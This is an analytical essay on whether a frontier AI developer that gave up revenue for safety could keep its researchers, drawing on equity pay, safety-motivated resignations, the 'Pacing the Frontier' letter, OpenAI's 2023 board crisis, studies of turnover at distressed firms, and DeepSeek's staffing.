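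How much a developer could save also depends on how many people it needs. A small laboratory can rely on its mission to hold down pay more easily than a company with thousands of staff. Suppose 100 researchers would work for a developer at half their outside pay, another 400 would accept 20% less, and everyone else wants full pay. If it needs only 100 people, it can offer half. If it needs 500 and pays comparable staff the same, as Anthropic does, it must offer all of them 80%. If it needs 1,000, it must offer everyone full pay and its mission saves it nothing.

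### Leaving over safety

Amodei's claim that responsible practices attract recruits can be taken further. If many researchers fear a race that every frontier developer has joined, a developer that put safety ahead of sales would offer them something they could not get elsewhere. It would lose some people who joined for the money, but it could recruit from all its rivals, and the recruits might accept less pay.

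Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over how to handle safety, and started a company with no product to sell. They could not have known that their stakes would be worth about $20 billion each. But a founder's stake in an AI start-up was already a good asset, so even they did not have to give up the chance of wealth to act on their principles.

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they jointly led a team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Besides his complaint about "shiny products", Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. A developer with reliable access to compute and less interest in products might have kept him without paying him more. But he chose Anthropic, where he also received shares in a fast-growing company.

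Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, took a clearer financial risk when he left that spring. OpenAI's exit terms allowed it to cancel even the vested equity of departing employees unless they promised not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused, although the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public, and he kept the equity. Weeks later he helped organise a letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation for raising concerns. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they said broad confidentiality agreements were stopping them from speaking out.

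Kokotajlo was prepared to lose nearly everything he owned, so pay alone could not have kept him at OpenAI. But others had accepted the same exit terms. He also did not train models, and OpenAI could keep building them without him.

Jacob Coxon's work was closer to the core of the business. He researched pretraining, the main stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned, accusing both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. His posts drew 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

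Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. If his grant vested evenly over four years, he would have received an eighth of it by staying those two months. He also gave up the rest, just as the company was preparing to go public. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which must have made the loss easier to bear.

Coxon might still have left a developer that gave up revenue. He objected to private companies racing to build superintelligence, and a developer with secure compute could keep building it while selling very little. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Giving up sales would relieve some of that pressure only if the developer also stopped trying to be first. *An Anthropic researcher quit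 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether, so no other developer gained him.

Several colleagues agreed with him and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Fear of the technology therefore doesn't predict who will leave. Some people resign because of it, while others stay because they think less careful companies would otherwise develop the technology first.

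### The July letter

Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks before he resigned. In this open letter, employees of AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 1,134 signatures on 28 July, and more people signed later. The signers included chief scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab, people a developer would find hard to replace.

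Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared the signatures that evening with each company's staff on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, published his figures:

| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The totals include recruiters and sales staff, so they don't show what share of researchers signed. Mowshowitz thinks far more than 4% of the best-known people did. If one in ten of these 1,095 signers would take a large pay cut to work for a safer developer, that developer could recruit from about 110 people. OpenAI had about that many employees in 2019, but a frontier developer now has thousands.

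Signing the letter was a much smaller sacrifice than taking a pay cut. Amodei signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most signers were therefore publicly agreeing with their own employer. Still, 267 of them withheld their names, including people at Anthropic and OpenAI, so some evidently thought signing was risky.

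The signers asked for a way for everyone to slow down together, rather than for any developer to slow down alone. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic commented, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and opposed slowing down while competitors carried on. The Decoder points out that the signers disagreed, and that some didn't think a slowdown was needed yet. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, thought the current pace was not yet dangerous but wanted the option to slow down.

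A developer with secure compute could answer part of their objection, because it could give up revenue without falling behind in research. At least one signer, Grace Atwood of Anthropic, wanted something close to this. She wrote that slowing down should mean moving more of the industry's effort into safety research rather than doing less research. But she too was asking the whole industry to make the change. Anthropic has since told investors that it will not pace the frontier alone, as Mowshowitz notes in his commentary on its filing.

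### Pressure from inside

Because researchers are scarce, they can also change a company without leaving it. OpenAI staff did this in November 2023, when most of them threatened to resign unless the board brought Altman back. In 2026, some used their influence to push for regulation. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees say they also helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits.

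An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep the best researchers. The remark is striking because investors usually lose the most when a company sells less. But the investor is anonymous, and neither recommendation has to reduce revenue much. An audit law, for example, applies to OpenAI's rivals too, so OpenAI can support one without giving them an advantage.

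OpenAI disputes that its staff drove the change, and told Curi that its positions mainly reflect how fast its technology is advancing. Executives were also responding to public hostility and to safety incidents at their companies, and would rather help write the rules than have no say in them. OpenAI also sets limits on its staff, and fired three employees it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Still, these events suggest that researchers can make a company change its position on issues they care about. A developer that wanted to give up revenue would have to persuade the same researchers, and some of them might use their influence to stop it.

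### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic took a larger commercial risk in February 2026, when the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that it remove restrictions on the military's use of Claude. He reportedly wanted to use it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If Anthropic refused, it stood to lose a $200 million contract, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Stands Firm Against Demands for Its Technology by the Pentagon*. The government also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could have barred it from doing business with any company that worked with the military (Fortune, 2026).

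Anthropic refused, and its employees cheered the decision online. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a public letter supporting it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). After the government applied the label and Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief on Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Publicly helping a competitor is a stronger sign of conviction than signing a letter endorsed by one's own employer. Curi adds that Anthropic's researchers later complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

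People who admire a company don't necessarily join it. Jeff Dean was among those who filed the brief, but when he left Google he founded his own company. Any effect of the dispute on Anthropic's recruiting would also be hard to pick out, because the company was already hiring so quickly for other reasons.

The stand also cost Anthropic little. The contract was worth about 2% of a year's sales at the rate the company had reached by the end of 2025. Losing every customer with military business would have cost far more, and Anthropic accepted that risk, but its sales and share price both rose sharply that spring. Its staff could be proud of the decision while growing richer. They might have supported it just as strongly if it had halved the value of their shares, but this case doesn't show whether they would have.

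### Recruits who come for the money

Amodei reportedly worries about recruits who come for the money, and he has good reason to. At least 82% of the people Anthropic employed when it listed had joined since the end of 2024, while its shares were rising sharply. Some applicants reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for its interviews. Aline Lerner, who founded a coaching company, told Bloomberg that it makes sense to spend a few thousand dollars to earn $200,000 more a year, according to Fortune (2026). Applicants who pay for coaching may also care about safety, but the higher salary would justify the cost even if they didn't.

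Irpan's loop at OpenAI, in which a company's mission attracts people who then make it act on that mission, can also form around money. A company whose shares keep rising attracts people who want that to continue and will resist anything that stops it. The letter is slight evidence of how far this has gone. Signers were three times as common at Anthropic as at OpenAI, relative to staff, so rapid hiring had not made Anthropic an ordinary company. But only 546 people there signed, fewer than already worked there at the end of 2024, so those hired since might have signed at the same rate as everyone else or hardly at all.

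If Anthropic gave up revenue now, it would be asking for a sacrifice from a very different workforce than it had in 2022, when it held back the first Claude. A new developer would find this easier if it announced before hiring anyone that it would give up revenue, because people who wanted fast-growing shares would not apply.

### Shares that staff mean to give away

Many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes charities preparing for gifts from these researchers, including some charities that work on neglected causes such as wild animals. People who plan to give their wealth away may care more about their employer's share price than other employees do.

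Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity. Sataua (2026) calculated in October, in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, that the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued it at $112 billion at the November listing price. It would have been worth about $100 billion at the share price's low the following week and $166 billion at its high on 3 December, though the founders had promised nothing more in the meantime. Anthropic's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing, into a public benefit fund.

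Employees have another reason to watch the share price, because Anthropic matches some of their donations. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports matching of up to three to one. Anthropic later advertised one-to-one matching on up to a quarter of an employee's grant. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes the cost as a non-cash expense, which suggests that the company pays it in shares.

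Suppose an early employee has $10 million in shares and gives half of them to charity, and Anthropic donates three shares for each of hers. The charities receive $20 million and she keeps $5 million. If the share price had halved before she gave, the charities would have received $10 million and she would have kept $2.5 million, so the charities would have lost four times as much as she did.

Planning to give money away also keeps extra money valuable to someone who already has enough. The researcher whose grant had an even chance of paying $8 million or nothing valued it at only $2 million when she had little money, because each extra million mattered less to her than the one before. A large charity can do about as much good with its eighth million as with its first. If she meant to give everything away, she would value the grant at its average of $4 million, and a patron could not replace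 it with less. She also wouldn't reach a point where she had enough and felt free to work for less. According to Pollard, many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, so their plans will depend on the share price for months.

The causes she wants to fund matter too. If she planned to pay for research on AI safety, she might regard the revenue her employer gives up for safety as a donation to the same cause, and the developer might do more with its compute than she could with her money. If she cares most about global health or farm animals, a safer model is no substitute for her donations, and the developer would be funding its own cause partly with money she would have given to hers.

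### When mission and pay point the same way

Anthropic's high retention rate and its refusal to match Meta's offers don't show how many of its researchers would stay for much less money, because both date from a period when staff did not have to choose between the mission and money. Two researchers could both sincerely say that they stay for the mission, even if one would stay for a tenth of her pay and the other would leave if his shares lost half their value. As long as the shares are rising, they behave in the same way.

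People who gave up money, or were ready to, are better evidence. Kokotajlo and Coxon show that some researchers will do so for their beliefs, and Coxon's case shows that these include people who build the models. But both men were leaving a developer they distrusted. Resignations can't show how many researchers would accept lower pay year after year to stay at a developer they trusted, which would require a different kind of commitment. Stern's method could come closer, because researchers often hold offers from several developers at once, and the offers they turn down would show how much money they gave up to work for the employer they chose. Someone would still have to value the shares in each offer, and the researchers themselves might value them very differently.

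Staff who are devoted to the mission may also want their employer to earn money. Many of Anthropic's employees presumably accept its argument that commercial success brings influence over policy and industry norms. If the company gave up revenue, they might think it had also given up its best chance to do good, and leave for that reason rather than for the money. Assured access to compute would ease part of their worry, since the company could still do safety research on frontier models. It would be harder to persuade them that governments and rivals would listen to a company with few customers.

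## What giving up revenue would do to researchers' pay and to departures

A developer could give up revenue by refusing one contract or by dropping out of the race altogether, and Premise 3 doesn't distinguish between the two. They would have very different effects on its share price, and the developer would lose its place at the frontier only if it fell behind.

### Declining a product, growing slowly or falling behind

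The mildest way to give up revenue is to decline one product or one customer. Investors would then lower their forecasts by roughly the lost earnings, so declining a product expected to bring in 5% of future sales might lower the share price by 5%. Staff at listed companies see larger changes than that. According to Stan, Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day and 9% lower, at $88.30, on the second. New recruits would lose nothing, and the developer's models would be as good as before.

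The larger danger is that investors take the refusal as a sign that the developer will give up more revenue. If they saw a one-in-five chance that it would later give up half its revenue, the shares might fall by another 10%.

A developer could also grow more slowly while still training models as good as anyone's. If sales double every year, they reach eight times their starting level after three years. If they grow by 50% a year, they reach only 3.4 times that level, 58% lower than if they had doubled each year. Staff's shares could then lose over half their value even though sales had more than tripled.

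Anthropic's growth has already slowed, though not by choice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures that imply growth of about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Yet Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that the third-quarter figure reduced the company's value by only about 4%. Traders already knew that its models had been through a difficult period, and he thought growth would probably pick up again. A developer that announced a permanent slowdown couldn't expect investors to be so patient.

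Fixed costs make profit fall by a larger percentage than sales. A company with $100 billion in sales and $80 billion in fixed costs earns $20 billion, so if it loses a tenth of its sales, it loses half its profit. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's cloud commitments could squeeze its margins in this way if demand slowed. A patron who took over the compute bill would remove that pressure, and the shares might then fall less than one would expect from the lost sales. But the patron would probably want something in return, such as new shares or a promise not to pay its money out to shareholders.

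Falling behind rivals would hurt a developer much more than giving up revenue. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so a developer with weaker models could also lose sales it had meant to keep. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Investors who believe this would expect very little from a developer that gave up working on it. The developer's existing shares would lose most of their value, recruits would doubt that new shares were worth having, and researchers who wanted to work on the best models would have to go elsewhere.

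A developer with secure compute would fall behind only if it stopped training strong models or lost the people who knew how to train them. Falling behind could therefore result from researchers leaving, as well as cause them to leave.

### The choice to stay, written as a sum

A researcher deciding whether to stay for another year can compare her outside offer with

C + gE + F + M.

C is a researcher's cash pay for the year. E is the value of her shares that vest during the year, at the price before the developer gave up revenue, and g is the price she expects when she can sell, divided by that earlier price. F and M are what frontier work and the developer's mission are worth to her, in dollars. She stays if C + gE + F + M is at least as high as the same sum for the best job she could get elsewhere.

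In an invented example, a researcher earns $0.5 million a year in cash, and 20,000 of her shares vest each year. The shares trade at $100, so E, the current value of the shares that vest in a year, is $2 million. She expects the price to double, so g is 2 and she values her pay for the year at $0.5 million + 2 × $2 million = $4.5 million. If the developer gives up revenue and she now expects to sell at $100, g is 1 and she values her pay at $2.5 million.

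These numbers are close to real ones. In August, Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 (Fore, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, 2026). A doubling is also less than some of its staff have seen. Between May and the listing alone, the company's value rose by more than half, to about $1.5 trillion counting all the shares it might have to issue (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026).

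If the eventual share price moves in line with expected revenue, the invented researcher's pay would change as follows:

| What the developer does | Expected revenue | Eventual share price | Her pay for the year | Frontier standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | as before | $200 | $4.5 million | kept |
| Declines one product | 5% lower | $190 | $4.3 million | kept |
| Grows more slowly | 50% lower | $100 | $2.5 million | mostly kept |
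| Falls behind | 90% lower | $20 | $0.9 million | lost |

Suppose a rival offers her pay worth $4 million a year. She would turn it down if her developer had done no more than decline a product. If her developer were growing more slowly, she would accept unless she valued its work and mission at least $1.5 million a year more than the rival's. If it had fallen behind, its mission would have to make up for a $3.1 million gap and the loss of frontier work. Few people would value a mission that highly, though Kokotajlo's example shows that some do.

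The loss falls mainly on people who already hold grants. Suppose the share price drops from $100 to $50 on the day a developer announces that it will give up revenue. A researcher who joins the next week with a $2 million grant gets 40,000 shares instead of 20,000. If the price then doubles to $100, her shares are worth $4 million, the same as an earlier recruit would have had if the price had doubled from $100. She is worse off only if she thinks a slower developer is less likely to beat investors' forecasts. Existing staff's pay would recover as new grants replaced the old ones, if the developer kept granting the same dollar amounts, so pay would be most likely to make people leave in the first few years.

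### What it would cost to fill the gap

The hypothetical researcher loses $2 million a year when her developer grows more slowly. Replacing that in cash would cost $1 billion a year for 500 researchers like her and $4 billion a year for 2,000.

Compute costs far more than the pay gap. Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion for Anthropic's commitments came from its first filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives a higher total, from an amendment of 10 November, for purchases and leases, mostly of compute. Half, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. A year's pay gap would be 1.4% of that for 500 researchers and 5.7% for 2,000. According to Rijo, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter alone on compute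 that it rented at short notice, about $1 billion more than the yearly pay gap for 2,000 researchers.

The more a researcher had expected her shares to rise, the more she would lose if they stayed flat. If she had expected them to rise 4.5 times, as Anthropic's did between September 2025 and May 2026, she would lose $7 million a year. Making up that loss for 2,000 such researchers would cost $14 billion a year, about a fifth of annual compute payments. A cautious researcher would accept less than the full amount in cash, but Meta's experience suggests that some people would leave however much cash they were offered.

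A developer could instead grant staff new shares to make up for the lost value, at other shareholders' expense. Anthropic's staff held 1.03 billion unvested RSUs at the listing, worth $85 billion, and the company had about 18 billion shares, including those it might have to issue. If the company's value halved, it would have to grant another 1.2 billion shares or so to bring the RSUs back to $85 billion, and other shareholders would lose a further 6%. They could probably accept that, but they include employees with vested shares and the charities that expect to receive some.

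Issuing new shares could not make up for a collapse in the company's value. If the company lost 90% of its value, it would need to issue almost 22 billion shares to restore the same $85 billion, which is more shares than it has now. Other holders' stake would fall from 94% to 43%. They would probably object long before that to staff being the only ones who lost nothing.

Companies have restored the value of employees' equity before. In 2009, after its shares had fallen in the financial crisis, Google let employees swap stock options that had lost their value for new ones at the current price. *The Effect of Stock Option Repricing on Employee Turnover* (Carter and Lynch, 2004) compared companies that lowered the exercise price of such options in 1998 with companies that left similar options unchanged. Lowering the price seemed to reduce departures among employees in general but made little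 difference to whether executives left.

Anthropic's staff need this protection less than most option holders do. Their options have an average exercise price of $2.91, so even if the share price fell from $83 to $8.30, a typical option would still be worth more than $5.

### Why people who could leave would rather object

Vested shares don't tie a researcher to her employer, but they give her a strong reason to try to stop the developer from giving up revenue. Suppose the hypothetical researcher also owns 100,000 vested shares. If the price she expects falls from $200 to $100, she loses $10 million on those and $2 million on the shares that vest this year, so she has $12 million at stake before the developer acts. Once it has acted, the $10 million is gone wherever she works, and only the $2 million affects whether she leaves this year.

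At the listing price, halving the value of Anthropic's shares would have cost its employees about $116 billion on paper. The staff with the largest holdings are therefore likely to argue hardest against giving up revenue before the decision is made, and they are often senior people whom executives listen to.

Anthropic's employees may also be able to vote against a decision to give up revenue. Under Anthropic's registration statement, employees other than the founders receive a special class of shares that carries votes on limited matters but no right to profits. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. If the trust's directors chose to give up revenue and the founders disagreed, the employees' votes might help reverse the decision. Those votes would matter much less if the founders had made the decision, since the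 founders hold a majority on most questions.

Anthropic seems to have thought about this when hiring. Fore relays an Axios report that the company asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. In terms of the sum, gE would be zero and most of F would be gone, so candidates must judge whether C + M would be enough. One candidate wrote on an anonymous workplace site that they had answered honestly and "would not be happy". Most people who want the job can guess that a more selfless answer is safer, so the question probably reveals little about what they would do. But Anthropic can use it to warn them that this could happen, which makes it harder for them to complain later of a broken promise.

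### How departures can feed on each other

Researchers' choices to stay or leave affect their colleagues' choices, and treating each choice as independent would miss this effect. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, describes how such effects build up. In his model, each person joins in once a certain number of others have, and a slight difference in one person's threshold can completely change the group's behaviour.

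Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, and a fall in its share price makes ten of them resign. Another 15 would leave if at least ten colleagues had gone, and 20 more would leave if at least 25 had gone. The other 55 would stay regardless. The developer therefore loses 45 researchers, although only ten would have resigned over the share price alone.

If it had persuaded one particular researcher among the ten to stay, the other nine would have left and nobody would have followed them. A $2 million payment to that researcher would have kept 36 people. But nobody knows which researcher that is. Of two developers with almost identical staff, one could lose nine people and the other 45, and neither could have predicted it. A developer that pays everyone at the same level equally, as Anthropic does, would also have to break that rule to make such a payment, or offer the same payment to everyone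 at that level.

Researchers may leave because colleagues they admire have left, or because they suspect that someone who left early knew something they didn't. In *Turnover Contagion*, Felps, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) studied 45 branches of a regional bank and 1,038 departments of a hospitality company. They found that employees were more likely to quit when their co-workers were looking for other jobs, even after allowing for the employees' own job satisfaction. Bank and hotel staff are easier to replace than people who have trained a frontier model, so the loss of one colleague may matter more among researchers.

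If total compute stayed fixed, however, departures would leave more for each researcher who remained. For example, a developer with 1,000 researchers and 400 chips for each would have about 727 chips for each if 450 left. Some would welcome the extra compute, and ambitious junior researchers would find senior posts open to them. But a developer that loses compute along with its revenue can't offer its remaining staff either benefit for long.

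### Studies of staff in weakening companies

No frontier developer has given up revenue on a large scale, so no study has followed researchers at one that did. Studies by economists of companies that lost revenue involuntarily show who leaves a weakening employer and when.

Brown and Matsa's *Boarding a Sinking Ship?* (2016) found that major financial companies attracted fewer and weaker applicants as their finances worsened during the crisis of 2008 and 2009. The study used data on applications from a large online job-search platform. It measured each company's distress by the price of insurance against its default, which rises when investors think the company may fail. A survey showed that job seekers judged companies' finances fairly accurately.

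The effect was stronger for jobs that required a college degree, which suggests that AI researchers would notice trouble too. But it was also stronger where unemployment benefits were low, evidently because applicants feared ending up without work. Frontier researchers should worry much less about that, because several rival companies would hire them within weeks.

*Talent in Distressed Firms* (Baghai, Silva and colleagues, 2021) studied people already working at companies in financial distress. Sweden tested most young men for reasoning ability and for traits such as persistence and emotional stability when they enlisted for military service. The study linked those scores to employment records and found that companies approaching bankruptcy lost their most able workers, who are the people an AI developer should be most worried about losing.

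When talented workers leave a failing company, their departure may be a cause of the failure or a result of it. To tell which, Baghai and colleagues examined exporters whose sales fell because exchange rates moved against them, which the companies could not control. Talented workers left the exporters with large debts, but a similar drop in sales did not drive them away from those with little debt.

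Falling sales therefore drove out the most able Swedish workers only when the fall threatened the company's survival. A developer whose patron has paid for its compute resembles an exporter with little debt. Without a patron, Anthropic would be more like an indebted exporter because, according to EconoTimes, it may have to pay for some of its compute even if it doesn't use it. Amodei has said that the company plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. That should allow it to give up some revenue, but probably not half.

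Swedish workers, however, were seldom paid mostly in shares. A fall in sales threatened their jobs, whereas it would cut an AI researcher's pay even if her job were safe.

In *The Option to Quit*, Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) studied American companies that gave large stock option grants to employees throughout the company. Fewer employees left in the years after a grant. Companies that make large grants may differ from others in other ways, so the study also used unexpected changes in the value of unvested options. The results supported the view that the options themselves kept people from leaving. But departures rose in the third year after the grant by as much as they had fallen before, so the options delayed departures rather than preventing them.

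If shares work the same way at AI developers, some of the people who resigned when a developer gave up revenue would have left within a few years anyway. The lasting loss of staff would then be smaller than the number of resignations in the first months. Those resignations could still do great harm if they came in the middle of a training run.

Choosing to earn less also differs from being in financial distress. A distressed company cuts jobs and research budgets, and its best people may leave because they think its managers are incompetent. A developer with a patron could keep its budget, raise salaries and explain its reasons in advance. Some staff would admire the decision, and the developer might attract people from rivals, which distressed companies rarely do.

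In other respects, giving up revenue by choice makes it harder to keep staff than losing it involuntarily. Most banks were in trouble at once during the financial crisis, whereas a developer that acted alone would face healthy rivals eager to hire its researchers. Those researchers would also know that their managers had chosen the loss and could reverse it, so they might get their money back by threatening to resign, which employees of a bankrupt company can't do.

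### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a threat to leave can be. On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them all jobs. The board agreed to his return late on Tuesday.

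An employee share sale was pending at the time. The Information had reported that the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the purchase at a valuation of at least $80 billion, up from $27 billion about six months earlier. An employee whose stake had been worth $1 million in the spring could expect it to be worth almost $3 million. The valuation was more than 60 times OpenAI's annualised revenue, so it depended almost entirely on future growth. If the company fell apart that week, nobody would pay that price. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

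Staff had a great deal to lose, so money is an obvious explanation for the signatures, but many signers had no immediate payout at stake. OpenAI had only about 400 employees at the time of the earlier sale, so at least 370 of the 770 had joined since then. Under the company's usual one-year cliff, these newer employees had no vested shares to sell in the pending deal. Even if all 400 longer-serving employees signed, at least 300 of the signatures must have come from the newer group. They may still have signed for financial reasons, because their unvested equity would gain from OpenAI's survival.

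Many signers also seem to have been angry with the board, which had removed a popular chief executive without warning and never fully explained why to staff. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. He had as much reason as anyone to care about OpenAI's mission, and he may have concluded that the company's collapse would harm it.

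Helen Toner, another of the directors, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that staff heard they had only two choices, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company. In her view, some went along because they were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, while others loved their team or their work. She added that people were afraid of opposing Altman in case he came back. Toner had lost her seat over the affair and had reason to play down his popularity, but she did not claim money was the whole explanation.

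The letter had about 500 signatures when it appeared on Monday morning and more than 700 by the evening. That speed suggests that some employees also signed because enough of their colleagues already had. With most of the company on the list, a missing name stood out. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign and that many had no wish to work at Microsoft. Signing involved little risk as long as nobody expected to have to carry out the threat.

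Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. The company already supplied OpenAI's compute and had rights to its models, so a team that moved there could have resumed its work fairly quickly. A Microsoft executive also said the company would match people's pay. If every signer had trusted that promise, the share sale would have mattered less to them, and money would explain less of what they did. A developer that gave up revenue should expect rivals to make its whole staff a similar offer, though few could match Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology.

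The board had not proposed giving up revenue, so the affair is only an indirect test of how researchers would respond if it had. The closest it came, according to The New York Times, was when executives warned that the company might collapse and Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Very few staff seem to have agreed. But she was talking about the end of their employer, whereas a developer that only grew more slowly would keep its models, compute and teams.

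OpenAI's staff also did not have to choose between their leader and their shares, because bringing Altman back would protect both. If a developer's founders decided to give up revenue, staff who trusted them would have to oppose them to protect their own wealth. At Anthropic, the founders control most of the votes and have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so a decision to give up revenue would more likely come from them.

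## Developers that had little revenue and what happened to their staff

DeepSeek, OpenAI in its first years and several recent start-ups hired strong researchers while selling little or nothing. If a patron's money or a sense of mission kept those people, premise 4 is wrong, because something other than revenue can make up for a gap in pay. But some of these developers paid their staff in shares that were valuable only because investors expected sales later, which a developer that had given up revenue could not do.

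### DeepSeek on a hedge fund's money

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund. He said in an interview with DarkWaves, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), that he put the models in a separate company because they had no direct connection with trading. He also met a few investors that year and proposed a cap on their returns. None invested, according to LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), and DeepSeek took no outside money for three years.

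DeepSeek's revenue in 2025 was probably about $7 million. The Information reported that it earned about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times the total for 2025. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* relays an estimate that the company spends $300 million to $500 million a year. On those figures, sales covered around 2% of its costs in 2025. DeepSeek published a much higher revenue figure in February 2025, $562,000 a day, but it was theoretical and priced all use of its models as if everyone had paid.

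Liang could have earned more revenue at DeepSeek. Minutes of a four-hour meeting he held with investors leaked in July 2026, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes a company that had considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them. Researchers were supposed to spend no more than half their time on required work, and could use the rest for any project that interested them if compute was available. When Fan and Li (2026) wrote *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, they had not verified the leaked text, but Bloomberg had separately reported that DeepSeek's managers told investors they would put groundbreaking research ahead of short-term sales. According to LabIndex, most staff go home by seven in the evening, which is rare at an AI developer.

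DeepSeek had much less compute than its American rivals, and American export controls limited what it could buy. Its models have stayed some months behind the best, with an average gap of about seven months according to an outside estimate cited by Tech Buzz China. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company's largest new model passed 67% of 30 difficult coding tasks from its own engineers, compared with 70% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier. DeepSeek's staff seem fairly content with the model despite the gap. Of 85 developers and researchers who used it for daily coding, 52% said it could be their main coding model and fewer than 9% said it could not, although a survey by their employer probably overstates their approval.

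By October 2026 an updated version of DeepSeek's smaller model scored 45 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). That was one point more than Meta's Muse Wonder and 20 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. DeepSeek had never made the largest offers to researchers, yet its model roughly matched one from the laboratory Meta built by making such offers.

### How many people DeepSeek lost

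Three departures received most of the attention. Luo Fuli, who helped develop DeepSeek's V2 model, joined the electronics company Xiaomi in November 2025 and now leads work on its MiMo models. Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first language model, went to Tencent. Guo Daya, a main author of the reasoning model R1, left for ByteDance in March 2026. Tech Buzz China reports that Guo's new pay is close to 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year, but iFeng (凤凰网) reports a similar sum for the total package, which would make the yearly amount much smaller.

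Estimates of DeepSeek's headcount vary widely because they cover different groups at different dates. LabIndex gives about 200 staff in early 2026, including at least 100 researchers. The V4 report, published in late April, credits 270 people under research and engineering and almost 50 under business and compliance. This list probably overstates the number of staff, since it can include interns and people who have left. It is still the best basis for a departure rate because DeepSeek marks which of the people on it have left.

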